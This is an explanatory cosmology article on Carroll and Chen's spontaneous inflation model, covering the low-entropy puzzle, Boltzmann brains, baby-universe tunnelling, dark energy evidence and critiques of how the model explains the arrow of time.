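# Carroll and Chen's spontaneous inflation and the Boltzmann brain problem

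## Why the early universe's low entropy is a puzzle

Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, increases toward the future, and this direction is called the arrow of time. Physicists can explain the increase if they assume that the universe began with very low entropy, but they have no agreed explanation of why it did. To explain this, Sean Carroll and Jennifer Chen proposed in *Spontaneous Inflation and the Origin of the Arrow of Time* (2004) that almost empty space occasionally fluctuates into a burst of rapid expansion, and that our Big Bang was one such event. Proposals that appeal to chance fluctuations face the Boltzmann brain problem, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. A Boltzmann brain is an observer who forms by chance, with false memories of an orderly past, and in some cosmological theories such observers vastly outnumber people who evolved on planets.

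### Entropy and the two directions of time

A gas in a box has a certain temperature and pressure, and an enormous number of arrangements of its molecules share those values. Physicists call each exact arrangement, with the position and momentum of every particle, a microstate. A macrostate is the set of all microstates that look the same on a large scale. Boltzmann's formula for entropy is

S = k log W,

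where W is the number of microstates in the macrostate (strictly, the volume they fill in phase space, the abstract space of all possible microstates) and k is a constant, set to 1 from here on.

Because entropy is a logarithm, a modest difference in S means a huge difference in W. A system that wanders from microstate to microstate will therefore almost certainly pass from smaller macrostates into larger ones. This is the second law of thermodynamics. The law is statistical, so entropy can drop by chance. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, gives the probability of a drop of size ΔS as proportional to exp(−ΔS).

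The same reasoning causes trouble when applied to the past. If a glass of water contains a half-melted ice cube at noon, nearly all the microstates that fit this description lead to a more melted cube at one o'clock. Reversing the velocity of every molecule at noon leaves the glass looking exactly the same, so the reversed microstate belongs to the same macrostate, and following it forward is the same as following the original backward. Nearly all the microstates must then also have had a more melted cube at eleven o'clock, which would mean that the ice formed spontaneously out of lukewarm water. Goldstein, Tumulka and Zanghì (2016), in *Is the Hypothesis About a Low Entropy Initial State of the Universe Necessary…?*, state the general result that most microstates of a macrostate with less than maximal entropy evolve towards higher entropy in both directions of time.

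Applied to the whole universe, this statistical argument gives us reason to doubt every record of the past. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) uses the example of someone who remembers that an ice cream was more frozen earlier. The argument implies that this memory is very probably false. It works very well for the future but gives absurd results for the past, so explaining the difference requires something besides reversible laws and the present macrostate.

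### How low the entropy was

Carroll and Chen put the entropy of the matter and radiation in the observable universe at about 10⁸⁸, nearly all of it in photons and neutrinos. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, and so to the square of its mass. A single black hole of a million solar masses has an entropy of about 10⁸⁹, more than all that matter and radiation. There are perhaps 10¹⁰ such black holes at the centres of galaxies, and their total entropy is around 10⁹⁹. If all the mass in the observable universe, some 10²² suns, were in one black hole, the entropy would be 10¹²¹.

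Later estimates have raised the black-hole figure, though they disagree about how far. In *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, Egan and Lineweaver (2009) estimated 3.1 × 10¹⁰⁴ because they included black holes a hundred times heavier than earlier budgets had. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the square of its mass, so the heaviest ones contribute most of the total. Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, used a newer model of black-hole masses and got only about 8.6 × 10¹⁰¹. Izaurieta, Quinzacara and Valdivia (2026), in *How greedy is the Universe?*, again got a figure near 10¹⁰⁴.

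The higher value looks safer. Izaurieta and colleagues take the local density of supermassive black holes to be about 4.2 × 10⁵ solar masses per cubic megaparsec. At that density, the total entropy would be roughly 5 × 10¹⁰² even if every such black hole weighed just 10⁷ solar masses, the bottom of the range that Profumo and colleagues counted. The revision matters little for the puzzle. Even 10¹⁰⁴ is seventeen powers of ten below 10¹²¹, and before black holes existed, the only entropy was that of matter and radiation, which newer estimates put at about 10⁹⁰.

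The early universe was a hot gas of nearly uniform temperature, smooth to about one part in 10⁵. Its entropy was low because of gravity. A uniform gas in a box is the textbook case of high entropy, but a large enough cloud of gas pulls itself into clumps, which can end as black holes, so smooth arrangements are rare for matter under gravity. Roger Penrose estimated that the possible initial states occupy only one part in 10 to the power 10¹²³ of the available phase space, as Goldstein and colleagues report.

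### Two classic answers

Boltzmann suggested both of the standard responses in the 1890s. One is to assume that the universe "started from a very improbable state". Richard Feynman later argued that physics needs to add this assumption to its laws, and the philosopher David Albert named it the past hypothesis. It excludes nearly all the microstates that fit the present, leaving only those that evolved from a low-entropy beginning. For these, memories and fossils are reliable, and the usual statistics still hold for the future.

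The objection is that this postulates what needed explaining. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) also points out that Boltzmann's reasoning has succeeded for closed systems inside the universe, so applying it to the whole universe is a further assumption. Some physicists think there is no better option than postulating the low entropy. Wald, in *The Arrow of Time and the Initial Conditions of the Universe*, argues that such special conditions could not plausibly have arisen through dynamics. Carroll and Chen concede that nobody can rule out a law that fixes the initial state, but they would rather derive the low entropy than assume it.

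Boltzmann's other suggestion, which he credited to his assistant Dr Schuetz, does not require the universe to have begun in a special state. Henri Poincaré had proved in 1890 that a system confined to a bounded phase space eventually returns arbitrarily close to any state it has been in. Ernst Zermelo objected that entropy therefore cannot rise forever. Boltzmann replied by supposing that the universe is infinitely old and, as a whole, in equilibrium. In this picture, some large regions fluctuate into low entropy and then return to equilibrium, and living things exist only in those regions. Inhabitants on either side of a dip in entropy call the low-entropy direction the past, much as people at different points on the Earth each call the direction to its centre "down".

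The formula exp(−ΔS) undermines the idea that our world is a fluctuation, because a fluctuation is overwhelmingly likely to be the smallest one that fits the facts we take as given. Even if we take the whole present state of the universe as given, it is far more probable that entropy fell only to its present value, which would make our fossils misleading, than that it fell to the much lower value of the Big Bang. Feynman's test was to look somewhere new. A fluctuation that produced one book about Napoleon would almost never produce a second one that agreed with it, yet historians and palaeontologists find agreeing evidence all the time.

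Arthur Eddington noted in 1931 that the existence of physicists does not require a galaxy, let alone billions of them. Albrecht and Sorbo extended this reasoning in *Can the universe afford inflation?* The smallest fluctuation that accounts for everything a person knows is that person's brain alone, with all its apparent memories of telescope images. It appears out of the chaos and immediately dissolves back into it. Restricting attention to places with observers does not avoid this problem, because the lone brain is an observer.

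### A universe that ends in de Sitter space

This matters to modern cosmology only if the universe in some way resembles an old box of gas in equilibrium. It may, because astronomers found in the late 1990s that cosmic expansion is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, written Λ, which is a fixed positive energy of the vacuum. As matter thins out, a universe with such a constant approaches de Sitter space, which is empty and expands forever.

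De Sitter space has a horizon at a distance R = √(3/Λ) from an observer. Beyond it, space recedes so fast that light from there never reaches the observer. Like a black hole's horizon, it has a temperature, T = 1/(2πR) in natural units, and an entropy proportional to its area. For the observed Λ, the temperature is about 10⁻³³ electronvolts, or 10⁻²⁹ kelvin. Profumo and colleagues calculate an entropy of 2.99 × 10¹²² for the present horizon, assuming the vacuum energy stays constant.

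In 2002, Dyson, Kleban and Susskind argued in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* that this brings Boltzmann's scenario back. They treated the region inside one observer's horizon as a complete, closed quantum system, by analogy with black holes. Its entropy is finite (they used 10¹²⁰ as a round number), so Poincaré's recurrence theorem applies. The region sits in equilibrium as thin, cold radiation. After a time of order exp(10¹²⁰) (a number so large that the unit makes no difference), it fluctuates into a state from which a Big Bang can follow.

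Dyson and colleagues put the entropy of today's observable universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so about exp(10¹⁰⁰) microstates look just like it. Only about exp(10¹⁰) of those could have evolved from the usual low-entropy start. The group worried that nearly every universe that looks like ours would therefore have arisen some other way, through a coincidence of particle motions that they call miraculous.

The problem gets worse if we count every world that could support life. One such world has the same chemical elements as ours, but its cosmic background radiation is at 10 degrees above absolute zero instead of 2.7. In any normal history, the extra heat would have destroyed the fragile nuclei early on. But the hotter world has more entropy, and therefore more microstates, so recurrences would produce it far more often than ours. Most inhabited worlds would then have features that no normal history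 could explain, and ours, where the helium abundance matches what nuclear physics predicts, would be an extremely rare exception.

Carroll also estimates how often a lone brain would form in the same setting. A brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, with a total energy of about 6 × 10³² electronvolts. Assembling it from thermal particles of 10⁻³³ electronvolts each removes about 10⁶⁶ of them from the thermal bath, which lowers the entropy by about 10⁶⁶. Brains should therefore appear at a rate of around exp(−10⁶⁶). New Big Bangs occur at a rate of only about exp(−10¹²⁰), so roughly exp(10¹²⁰) brains would form for each one.

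Dyson and colleagues assumed that the cosmological constant is fundamental, that a horizon encloses a complete and finite system, and that quantum evolution is unitary, meaning it preserves the number of distinct states. They suspected that the first assumption was wrong, while Carroll and Chen give up the second.

### Why inflation alone does not help

Inflation seems like an obvious solution, since cosmologists introduced it partly to explain why the universe is so smooth. In inflation, a hypothetical field called the inflaton drives a burst of accelerated expansion in the universe's first instants. While the field's potential energy stays nearly constant, distances grow by a factor of at least e^60, which flattens space and smooths out irregularities. The field then decays into hot matter and radiation, and the standard Big Bang history follows.

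In many models, inflation always continues somewhere, which is called eternal inflation. Quantum fluctuations keep the inflaton's energy high in some regions while it falls in others, and the inflating regions expand so quickly that their total volume keeps growing. Each region where inflation stops becomes a pocket universe with its own matter.

Inflation can begin only in a smooth patch, dominated by the inflaton's potential energy, with a radius of about a million Planck lengths (the Planck length, some 10⁻³⁵ metres, is the scale at which quantum gravity matters). Carroll and Chen, following an objection that they trace to Penrose, William Unruh, and Stefan Hollands and Robert Wald, explain why such a patch is very unlikely to arise by chance, despite its small size. Its entropy scales roughly as the square of its radius in Planck lengths, which gives 10¹². The patch and the present observable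 universe are the same system at two different times, so one can compare their numbers of microstates directly. The patch has about exp(10¹²), while the universe today has exp(10⁹⁹) or more. A state picked at random is therefore far more likely to be today's universe, including its galaxies, than the patch.

Hollands and Wald make this argument without entropy figures. They consider all the microstates that look like the present universe and run them backward. As space contracts, clumps of matter grow and black holes merge, usually ending in a highly uneven crunch. Very few of these histories would become smooth and push the inflaton back up to high energy. Reversible evolution preserves volume in phase space, so the tiny share of histories that would "anti-inflate" in reverse equals the share that began with inflation.

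Defenders of inflation dispute the use of time reversal. In *Inflationary Theory and Alternative Cosmology*, Lev Kofman, Andrei Linde and Viatcheslav Mukhanov argue that particle production at the end of inflation is irreversible, so the present state provides almost no information about how inflation began. In *Comment on Inflation and Alternative Cosmology*, Hollands and Wald agree that such processes are irreversible, but say they are the main evidence for a very special initial state. On this point Hollands and Wald seem to be right, since a low-entropy start produces irreversible behaviour. The defenders have a better reply if expansion creates new degrees of freedom, because the patch could then have had nearly all the entropy available to it at the time. But that means giving up unitary evolution, which Carroll and Chen keep.

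Albrecht and Sorbo object to the counting instead. They argue that if the patch forms inside a large de Sitter space, one should include the entropy of everything outside it, which stays in equilibrium. A small seed disturbs less of the space than a full-sized Big Bang does, so inflation becomes exponentially the more likely route. Carroll and Chen doubt that this argument can work for fluctuations around equilibrium. In equilibrium, every process is exactly as common as its time reverse, and a contracting universe that smooths itself out and undergoes inflation in reverse still seems much rarer than one that remains disordered as it collapses.

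Another option is to accept that the universe began in a special state. *Solutions to the Cosmic Initial Entropy Problem without Equilibrium Initial Conditions* (2017) holds that inflation solves the entropy problem, and takes inflationary conditions as given until physicists know more about the Planck scale. This assumption is a past hypothesis about the inflaton. Carroll and Chen want inflation to begin without such a hypothesis, so they ask what a generic state looks like once gravity is included.

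## Carroll and Chen's proposal, step by step

Carroll and Chen's 2004 paper is mainly about the arrow of time. They want to show how ordinary dynamics could lead from an unremarkable state to a hot, smooth, low-entropy Big Bang. They discuss the Boltzmann brain only briefly, as one reason why our universe cannot be a fluctuation out of equilibrium.

### One standard for past and future

Carroll and Chen use a test from the philosopher Huw Price to decide which conditions count as natural. Under Price's "double-standard principle", anything we call natural at the beginning of the universe must be equally natural at its end. Nobody expects a collapsing universe to smooth out and end almost perfectly uniform, so a beginning that uniform should seem just as strange. In Preposterous Universe's *Arrow of Time FAQ*, Carroll says people miss this because we are "terrible temporal chauvinists" who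 treat initial conditions more leniently than final ones.

In 1962, Thomas Gold had proposed a universe that passes the test. Its entropy is low at both ends, rising while space expands and falling while it contracts. Price argued that only low entropy at both ends could satisfy the principle. Carroll and Chen find this as arbitrary as a special beginning, because at every moment the universe would have to be arranged in exactly the right way to reach its special end. They propose high entropy in both the far past and far future, with our Big Bang as a small part of a much larger system.

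High entropy normally means equilibrium, where nothing happens apart from fluctuations, but this follows only if entropy has a maximum. Carroll and Chen illustrate the alternative with a particle moving in the potential V(x) = 1/x, a hill that is infinitely high at x = 0 and slopes downward forever. A particle with energy E comes in from infinity, slows down, stops at x = 1/E and goes back out. The potential has no minimum where the particle could settle, so x changes at every moment except the turning point.

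If entropy behaves like x, we should expect to find it changing. Observers on either side of the turning point would disagree about which direction is the past, as in Boltzmann's scenario, and we would not need to postulate a special beginning. Critics dispute whether the universe's entropy really has no maximum. Even if it has none, that alone would not explain galaxies, because a thin gas spreading through infinite space also gains entropy forever. Carroll and Chen therefore need to explain why growing entropy should produce Big Bangs.

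### How space empties out

They begin with a universe that has no vacuum energy and ask where a box of gas ends up. Gravity overcomes the gas pressure if the box is larger than the Jeans length,

λ = √(πv²/Gρ),

where v is the speed of sound in the gas, ρ its density and G Newton's constant. The gas then clumps, and given enough time the clumps become black holes. Even a planet or a dead star has some chance of collapsing into one through a quantum fluctuation.

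Penrose thought the natural state was a lumpy universe full of black holes. Carroll and Chen object that black holes slowly evaporate by emitting Hawking radiation, and a state that turns into something else cannot have maximal entropy. Proofs of certain versions of the second law for black holes confirm that the escaping radiation has more entropy than the hole had. A box with perfectly reflecting walls could hold a black hole in balance with its radiation, but any crack would let the radiation out.

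If the surrounding space is empty, the radiation disperses. If black holes instead fill all of space evenly, general relativity requires space as a whole to expand or contract. If it expands, the holes evaporate and the radiation thins out, but if it contracts, everything ends in a crunch.

Carroll and Chen argue that a universal crunch is not generic. One can surround any collapsing region with a larger empty one, and the collapse then produces only a black hole, which evaporates. This step is weak because it assumes that space is infinite. They concede that crunches can be generic in a finite universe and invite unconvinced readers to replace "empty space" with "empty space or a future singularity" in the rest of the argument.

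Carroll and Chen also argue more generally that spreading any collection of particles through a larger space raises its entropy, because each particle has more places to be. No conservation law prevents space from expanding in this way. A nearly empty universe has very little entropy per cubic metre but an enormous amount in total. They call their examples "anecdotal evidence", because nobody has a general formula for the entropy of gravitating systems. If they are right, the puzzle is why the universe contains any matter at all.

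### How empty space starts to inflate

With a small positive vacuum energy, the universe empties into de Sitter space, whose temperature Carroll and Chen round to 10⁻⁴³ GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts). This slight warmth makes every field fluctuate, including the inflaton. They give the inflaton the simple potential

V(φ) = ½m²φ² + V₀,

where φ is the value of the field, V₀ is today's vacuum energy and m is the inflaton's mass. They set m at about 10¹³ GeV, which gives density variations of the size that astronomers observe. The potential is shaped like a bowl, and in empty space the field sits at the bottom.

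Ordinary inflation can begin if the field climbs to about one Planck mass, or 10¹⁹ GeV. Eternal inflation requires more. During one expansion time (1/H, where H is the expansion rate), the field rolls downhill by a certain amount, while quantum fluctuations push it up or down by about H/2π. Higher in the bowl, space expands faster, so the pushes get larger and the field has less time to roll. The two effects are equal when

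φ² = √(3/16π) M³/m,

where M is the Planck mass. For the chosen inflaton mass, this happens at roughly 1,000 Planck masses. The patch must have a radius of at least 1/H, which at that height is about a thousand Planck lengths.

Above this value, inflation is eternal, and a pocket universe like ours begins wherever the field rolls back down.

To estimate how often a patch gets this high, Carroll and Chen average the field over the patch and assume that its value follows a bell curve centred on zero. Leaving out a less important factor in front, the probability is

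P ≈ exp(−φ²/2σ²),

where φ is the threshold for eternal inflation and σ² is the variance of the averaged field. The part of the variance that comes from the temperature T is about

σ² ≈ (T/2π) √(mT/2π) exp(−m/T).

The ratio m/T is 10⁵⁶, so the heat of de Sitter space almost never supplies enough energy for even one inflaton particle. That makes the variance proportional to exp(−10⁵⁶). Because the variance is in the denominator of an exponent, the probability is roughly exp(−exp(10⁵⁶)), or

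P ~ 10^(−10^(10⁵⁶))

for each patch-sized region of space and time. Carroll and Chen suspect that this is the "smallest positive number in the history of physics".

Carroll and Chen describe their figure as a minimum, not the real rate, because it leaves out the fluctuations that a quantum field has even at zero temperature. They discard that contribution because it would make ordinary flat space unstable too. The figure is far below even the exp(−10¹²⁰) that Dyson, Kleban and Susskind obtained for the return of a Big Bang in a finite de Sitter system.

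The argument works as long as the probability is greater than zero. De Sitter space expands forever, so it contains an infinite volume of space and time, and an event with any fixed, nonzero chance per patch will happen infinitely often. This remains true even if de Sitter space can decay into a state of lower energy, as some versions of string theory imply, provided the decay is slow compared with the expansion. New de Sitter space then forms faster than the decay removes it, even if the decay is faster than the fluctuations into inflation.

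Carroll and Chen use the same account to answer the objection that an inflating patch has implausibly low entropy. In their proposal, the patch grows out of empty de Sitter space, a state the universe reaches by itself, rather than being drawn at random from all possible states of our universe. The patch has little entropy, but they argue that it has more than the tiny piece of de Sitter space from which it came, so the second law holds throughout. They also give two arguments that most observers live in the aftermath of inflation.

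### The same story towards the past

None of these steps depends on a direction of time. Carroll and Chen start from an arbitrary state on a Cauchy surface, a slice of spacetime whose state determines everything before and after it. When they follow this state towards the future, the universe empties out and eventually begins to inflate in places. Because the laws are reversible, the same happens towards the past.

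The very distant past therefore contains other Big Bangs, whose inhabitants have an arrow of time opposite to ours. Each group sees the other as living in its past. Entropy is lowest on some slice in between, but it may be very high even there, and later inflation erases every trace of that slice. Critics question whether such a slice is generic. Carroll and Chen see not needing a slice of specially low entropy as an advantage over cyclic and "pre-Big-Bang" models, which in their view all require one.

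Carroll and Chen acknowledge that they calculated the field's fluctuations in a fixed de Sitter background and then "imagined" that gravity would respond by starting inflation. They also assumed that the universe has infinitely many degrees of freedom (independent ways in which it can vary) and that this number stays the same during expansion. Each degree of freedom must settle into its lowest-energy state as space empties. They think a proper treatment may need a theory of quantum gravity. When Carroll announced the paper in Preposterous Universe's *The Arrow of Time*, he said that most of its ideas had come from other people and that "a million questions" remained, especially about how inflation begins in empty space.

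### Baby universes and tunnelling

Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin had proposed one of those earlier ideas in 1998, suggesting that de Sitter space could restart inflation by tunnelling. In their version, the field passes through an energy barrier into a "false vacuum", a higher-energy state that is stable for a while. Carroll and Chen's 2004 potential has no barrier and no false vacuum, so the inflaton fluctuates up the side of the bowl instead.

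Carroll later described the mechanism differently. In *Is Our Universe Natural?* (2006), he wrote that the inflating bubble can branch off into a disconnected spacetime, a baby universe, but warned that such scenarios are "extremely speculative" and may be completely wrong. In his book *From Eternity to Here* (2010), the inflaton and space fluctuate together, and a region pinches off, connected to its parent by a narrow throat that then collapses. *On the Carroll-Chen Model* (2013), a critique, quotes Carroll as saying in 2008 that he and Chen had imagined the mechanism proposed by Edward Farhi, Alan Guth and Jemal Guven. That mechanism relies on tunnelling, which the 2004 paper had explicitly avoided. The critique concludes that the model has no clear account of how universes form.

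The criticism is fair, but the two versions differ less than it implies. Carroll and Chen noted in 2004 that their fluctuation would probably look like a small black hole from outside, and Farhi, Guth and Guven's baby universes are also hidden behind black holes. The later version also addresses a problem that the 2004 calculation left out by ignoring gravity's response. Farhi and Guth had shown that, in classical physics, an inflating region inside ordinary space must begin in a singularity, a point where the known laws break down.

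Tunnelling might avoid the singularity. A small bubble of false vacuum normally expands to some maximum radius and then collapses. The equations also permit a larger bubble that contracts to a minimum radius and then grows forever. In 1990, Farhi, Guth and Guven calculated the probability that a bubble of the first kind tunnels into one of the second. An outside observer would see only a black hole, while the new universe expands into its own space behind the horizon. The three physicists called their formula "highly plausible" but said they had no definitive answer.

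Tom Banks raised one of several objections, which Freivogel, Hubeny and colleagues (2005) report in *Inflation in AdS/CFT*. The inflating region typically has more entropy than the black hole around it, so the new universe would not fit if, as is widely held, a horizon's area limits what the hole can contain. Banks also raised broader doubts in *Heretics of the False Vacuum*. He found no case in which the decay of one vacuum into another makes unambiguous sense once gravity is included, although transitions between two de Sitter spaces seemed the most promising.

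Freivogel and colleagues make a sharper argument that applies to anti-de Sitter space, which has negative vacuum energy. Physicists can describe such a space by an equivalent quantum theory on its boundary. Matter assembled in the usual way is in a pure state, meaning its quantum description is complete. Freivogel and colleagues argue that a space with an inflating region behind a horizon corresponds to a mixed state, because the boundary theory leaves out part of the information. Unitary evolution never turns a pure state into a mixed one, so it could not create the region from such matter. Carroll and Chen accept unitarity, which makes this a serious problem for the later version. But our universe has positive vacuum energy, like de Sitter space, for which physicists have no comparably secure boundary theory. Freivogel and colleagues also did not identify the mistake in the tunnelling calculation.

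In *Three Impossible Theories*, Susskind (2021) objects on the basis of the second law. Suppose a black hole forms by chance around an observer in our future de Sitter space, and tunnelling then leaves the observer in an inflating universe. The entropy within the observer's horizon falls from about 10¹²⁰ to a far smaller value. The chance of this should be about exp(−10¹²⁰), but the rate that Farhi, Guth and Guven calculated does not depend on the original entropy and is too high by a factor of around exp(10¹²⁰).

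Susskind's argument relies on the same assumption as his 2002 paper with Dyson and Kleban, that a horizon encloses a complete and finite system. He calls this assumption a conjecture, and Carroll and Chen reject it. Their proposal seems to work only if new universes form faster than Susskind allows. If they formed only at the rate he allows, de Sitter space would be an equilibrium state after all, and inflation would be one more rare fluctuation.

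Recent work has not settled the matter. In *Quantum Transitions, Detailed Balance, Black Holes and Nothingness* (2023), Céspedes, de Alwis and colleagues calculated the tunnelling by another method and found that it can occur. For small black holes, their rates obey detailed balance, the rule that in equilibrium each process is as common as its reverse, so they do not provide the excess that Carroll and Chen need. The rule can fail for other masses.

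The original calculation also relies on a singular solution of the equations, and *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation* (2022) describes the meaning of that solution as still an open question. *End-of-the-World Branes and Inflationary Predictions for Rocky and Swampy Landscapes* (2024) leaves to future work whether universes form behind black-hole horizons much faster than detailed balance allows.

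*The Arrow Of Time In The Landscape* (2007) raises a different difficulty. It calls the proposal a "just wait" theory and argues that a high-entropy parent universe should be very irregular, yet it must produce extremely uniform baby universes. Carroll and Chen's emptying-out argument partly answers this, since they think high-entropy space is smooth because almost nothing is left in it. They still have to show that the new region inherits this smoothness when gravity responds to the fluctuation.

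### Is dark energy constant?

All versions of the proposal need de Sitter space, which requires a vacuum energy that stays positive. Carroll and Chen warned that if dark energy (whatever is making the expansion accelerate) changes over time, their discussion would change significantly and "perhaps become irrelevant". They had little reason to expect such a change in 2004, but there is now more evidence that it might be happening.

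The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies and uses a characteristic distance in their arrangement to measure how space has expanded. According to the review *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026), DESI's first data gave only a weak preference for changing dark energy when researchers combined them with the cosmic background radiation alone. Adding supernovae raised the preference to between 2.5 and 3.9σ, depending on the supernova sample. The second data release, in 2025, raised it to as much as 4.2σ. (Physicists usually require 5σ before they claim a discovery.)

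The Dark Energy Survey then recalibrated its supernovae. *Reassessing Evidence for Dark-Sector Interactions with Dynamical Dark Energy and DESI DR2* (2026) lists improvements including better matching of brightness measurements and an updated model of how supernovae brighten and fade. The preference fell to 3.2σ. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy…*, tested five models of changing dark energy with three supernova samples and found preferences between 2.1 and 3.7σ. A constant vacuum energy is therefore still possible, but the hint of change remains after the recalibration.

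If the change is real, its effect on the proposal depends on what dark energy does in the far future, which these measurements cannot determine. If dark energy fades to nothing, space would keep cooling towards absolute zero, and the fluctuation into inflation might never happen. If it settles at a smaller positive value, the universe would still approach a de Sitter space, though a colder one, and Carroll and Chen's argument could still apply.

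## Whether the proposal explains the arrow of time

Even if dark energy is constant and empty space does sometimes begin to inflate, Carroll and Chen's account of the arrow of time could still fail. It requires that a universe without a maximum entropy normally has an arrow, that a spacetime of the kind they describe can exist, and that entropy has no upper limit. Critics have disputed all three claims. The link between unlimited entropy and an arrow is the easiest to study, because it appears in a very simple gas.

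### A gas without a box

In *Infinite Phase Space and the Two-Headed Arrow of Time*, Guth (2013) presented a model he developed with Carroll and Chien-Yao Tseng, in which a large number of noninteracting particles move through infinite empty space. Since nothing confines them, the gas can spread forever. Guth argued that if the maximum entropy is infinite, "then any entropy is a low entropy".

Guth draws the starting positions and velocities at random, from probabilities that add up to one. Nearly all the particles must then start inside some sphere, though it may be very large. At first some move inward and others outward, so the entropy may rise or fall. After a long time, every moving particle is far outside the sphere and the gas spreads. The same happens going backward in time from the start, which gives two opposite arrows of time, separated by a period with no clear arrow.

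Goldstein and colleagues worked out the mathematics. Let y be the average squared distance of the particles from their common centre. Each particle moves in a straight line at constant speed, so its squared distance is a quadratic function of time, and so is the average. In suitable units,

y = x² + b,

where x is the time since the gas was at its smallest and b is its size at that moment. If y is the only large-scale property we use to describe the gas, its entropy is

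S = ½(3N − 5) log y + constant.

In Carroll and Chen's proposal, every history has exactly one moment of lowest entropy, and entropy rises without limit from it in both directions of time. This result doesn't require a special starting state.

The result depends on how we describe the gas. Goldstein and colleagues note that if we also track how velocities vary from place to place, as the kinetic theory of gases does, the entropy of this gas never changes. The model shows that an arrow of time is possible without a past hypothesis, but only relative to a choice of large-scale variables.

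### Can any state be typical?

The statistical argument that entropy should rise towards the past as well as the future applies to the gas too. Someone who knew only the present size of the gas would have to conclude that it was near its minimum. Goldstein and colleagues show this with a simplified formula, in which the probability of x for any given size is

p(x) = exp(−x²)/√π.

More than 90% of the possible states lie between x = −2 and x = 2, however large the gas is.

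But if we follow a single history from x = −100 to x = 100 and pick a moment at random, the chance of landing between −2 and 2 is 4/200, or 2%, because phase-space volume is spread evenly along a history. The chance is smaller for a longer stretch.

Unlike with ordinary probabilities, it matters here whether we sort the possibilities by size or by history. This is because the total volume of phase space and the volume near the minimum are both infinite, so their ratio is undefined. Guth illustrates the problem with an argument from the physicist Aron Wall, in which a machine produces two real numbers, A and then B, with every real number equally likely. By symmetry, B has an even chance of being further from zero than A. But once we know A, only a finite range of numbers is closer to zero and an infinite range is further away, so B is certain to be further. These two results contradict each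 other, so no such machine can exist.

We can force an answer by ignoring everything beyond some cutoff. Most states lie near the minimum if we limit the size of the gas, but few do if we limit the time since the minimum, and the physics of the gas gives no reason to prefer either cutoff.

In *Arrows of time and the beginning of the universe* (2013), Vilenkin concludes that if entropy has no upper limit, there is "no such thing as a generic" state. He would prefer a theory of initial conditions, perhaps from quantum cosmology. Carroll and Chen admit they have no reliable way of measuring the space of possible states.

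Goldstein and colleagues avoid the difficulty by considering whole histories. In their view, a theory explains a phenomenon if the phenomenon occurs in nearly all the histories it allows. Every history of the gas has an arrow, so the result does not depend on how one counts. This is a good answer for the gas, but Carroll and Chen claim only that an arrow is typical in their universe, and "typical" again requires some way of counting.

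Nikolić raised a different objection in *Comment on "Spontaneous Inflation and the Origin of the Arrow of Time"* (2004). He argued that the slice of Carroll and Chen's universe with two arrows of time cannot be typical, because entropy increases in a single direction of time on every other slice.

The gas example partly addresses this. The moment when the gas is at its smallest is rare, but the laws of motion guarantee that every history includes one, so a moment can be exceptional without the universe being fine-tuned to produce it.

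Nikolić also asks why the whole universe should turn around on a single slice. The gas example doesn't answer this, because the gas has a finite number of particles and one overall size, while Carroll and Chen's Cauchy surface is infinite. Nikolić suggests that each region acquires an arrow of time in one direction or the other by chance, and that inflation then stretches a small region with a single arrow until it covers everything we see. This would keep most of the proposal, dropping only the universal turning point.

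In *Time arrow without past hypothesis*, Arrighi, Dowek and Durbec (2023) proved a similar result for a model in which space itself expands. Particles travel in both directions around a ring of sites. A site that holds two particles splits in two, and two neighbouring sites merge if they hold particles that are back to back. These rules are reversible, yet any ring with at least one particle going each way eventually grows, whether one runs them forward or backward. After n steps, the ring's size is of order √n in one time direction and n in the other, and its entropy grows as log n in both.

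Carroll and Chen had only assumed that reversible laws allow this kind of endless expansion, so the proof removes one reason for doubt. But as the ring grows, the particles thin out, and Arrighi and colleagues show that the average entropy of a neighbourhood of fixed size falls to zero. Inhabitants would soon see no arrow of time, even though the total entropy would still be rising. In simulations, the group delayed this by making the particles collide inelastically, which formed clumps.

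### Trusting records of the past

Even if nearly every history has an arrow, our memories and fossils are reliable only if we are well away from the entropy minimum. The past hypothesis guarantees this by assumption. Without it, we need another reason to reject the calculation that places us near the minimum.

Goldstein and colleagues argue from the order in which we learn things. Before we have any theory of microstates, we infer from bones that dinosaurs existed, and we rely on evidence of this kind to arrive at the theory. We can then use the theory to work out which microstates fit the present, but it does not entitle us to treat them all as equally likely and throw out the evidence.

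Lazarovici and Reichert (2020) argue in *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis* that if the theory itself implies that almost every history has an arrow, then anyone who always infers a past of higher entropy will be wrong at almost every moment. They recommend inferring the past that would make the present macrostate probable, rather than the past that is most probable given that macrostate. Dinosaur bones, for example, are probable if dinosaurs once lived, but not if the past was only a chance arrangement of molecules. By this rule, we infer the low entropy of the past from evidence, so we do not need it as an axiom.

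The phrase "almost every moment" is the weak point because it relies on counting along histories. Lazarovici and Reichert admit that some formal ambiguity remains. Still, unlimited entropy helps. In Boltzmann's universe of fluctuations around equilibrium, we are at the bottom of a shallow dip in entropy under both ways of counting. In the gas, the two ways give different results, so trusting our records is at least consistent.

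Lazarovici and Reichert also offer a more realistic example, in which N point masses attract one another by Newton's law of gravity. They describe the system by its total energy E, its moment of inertia I (a measure of how spread out the masses are) and the size U of its gravitational potential energy. They estimate its entropy as

S ≈ (3N/2) [log(E + U) + log I].

The masses can gain entropy by spreading out, which raises I, or by clustering and speeding up, which raises U. If E is not negative, I has a single minimum, because its second time derivative, 4E + 2U, is positive. Over long times, the masses typically form clusters that move apart, much like galaxies. This makes the example more useful than a thin gas, in which no clusters form.

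The proposal does not explain why the early universe was so smooth. Lazarovici and Reichert answer anyone who asks why entropy is as low as it is with, "If it was any higher, you'd be still complaining!" They have a point, since any finite value is low compared with infinity. But the puzzle about the Big Bang is about a particular arrangement of matter, and their reply does not explain why gravity had not already made that matter clumpy.

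Julian Barbour, Tim Koslowski and Flavio Mercati try to solve both problems by changing what counts as a different state. They keep only the angles and relative distances between the masses and ignore the system's overall size. The space of possible histories then has a finite volume, so ordinary probabilities make sense. With the measure they propose, almost every history passes through a very uniform state at its midpoint, which they call the Janus point. Lazarovici and Reichert report that calculations for three particles and simulations with many more support this, but that nobody has proved it in general.

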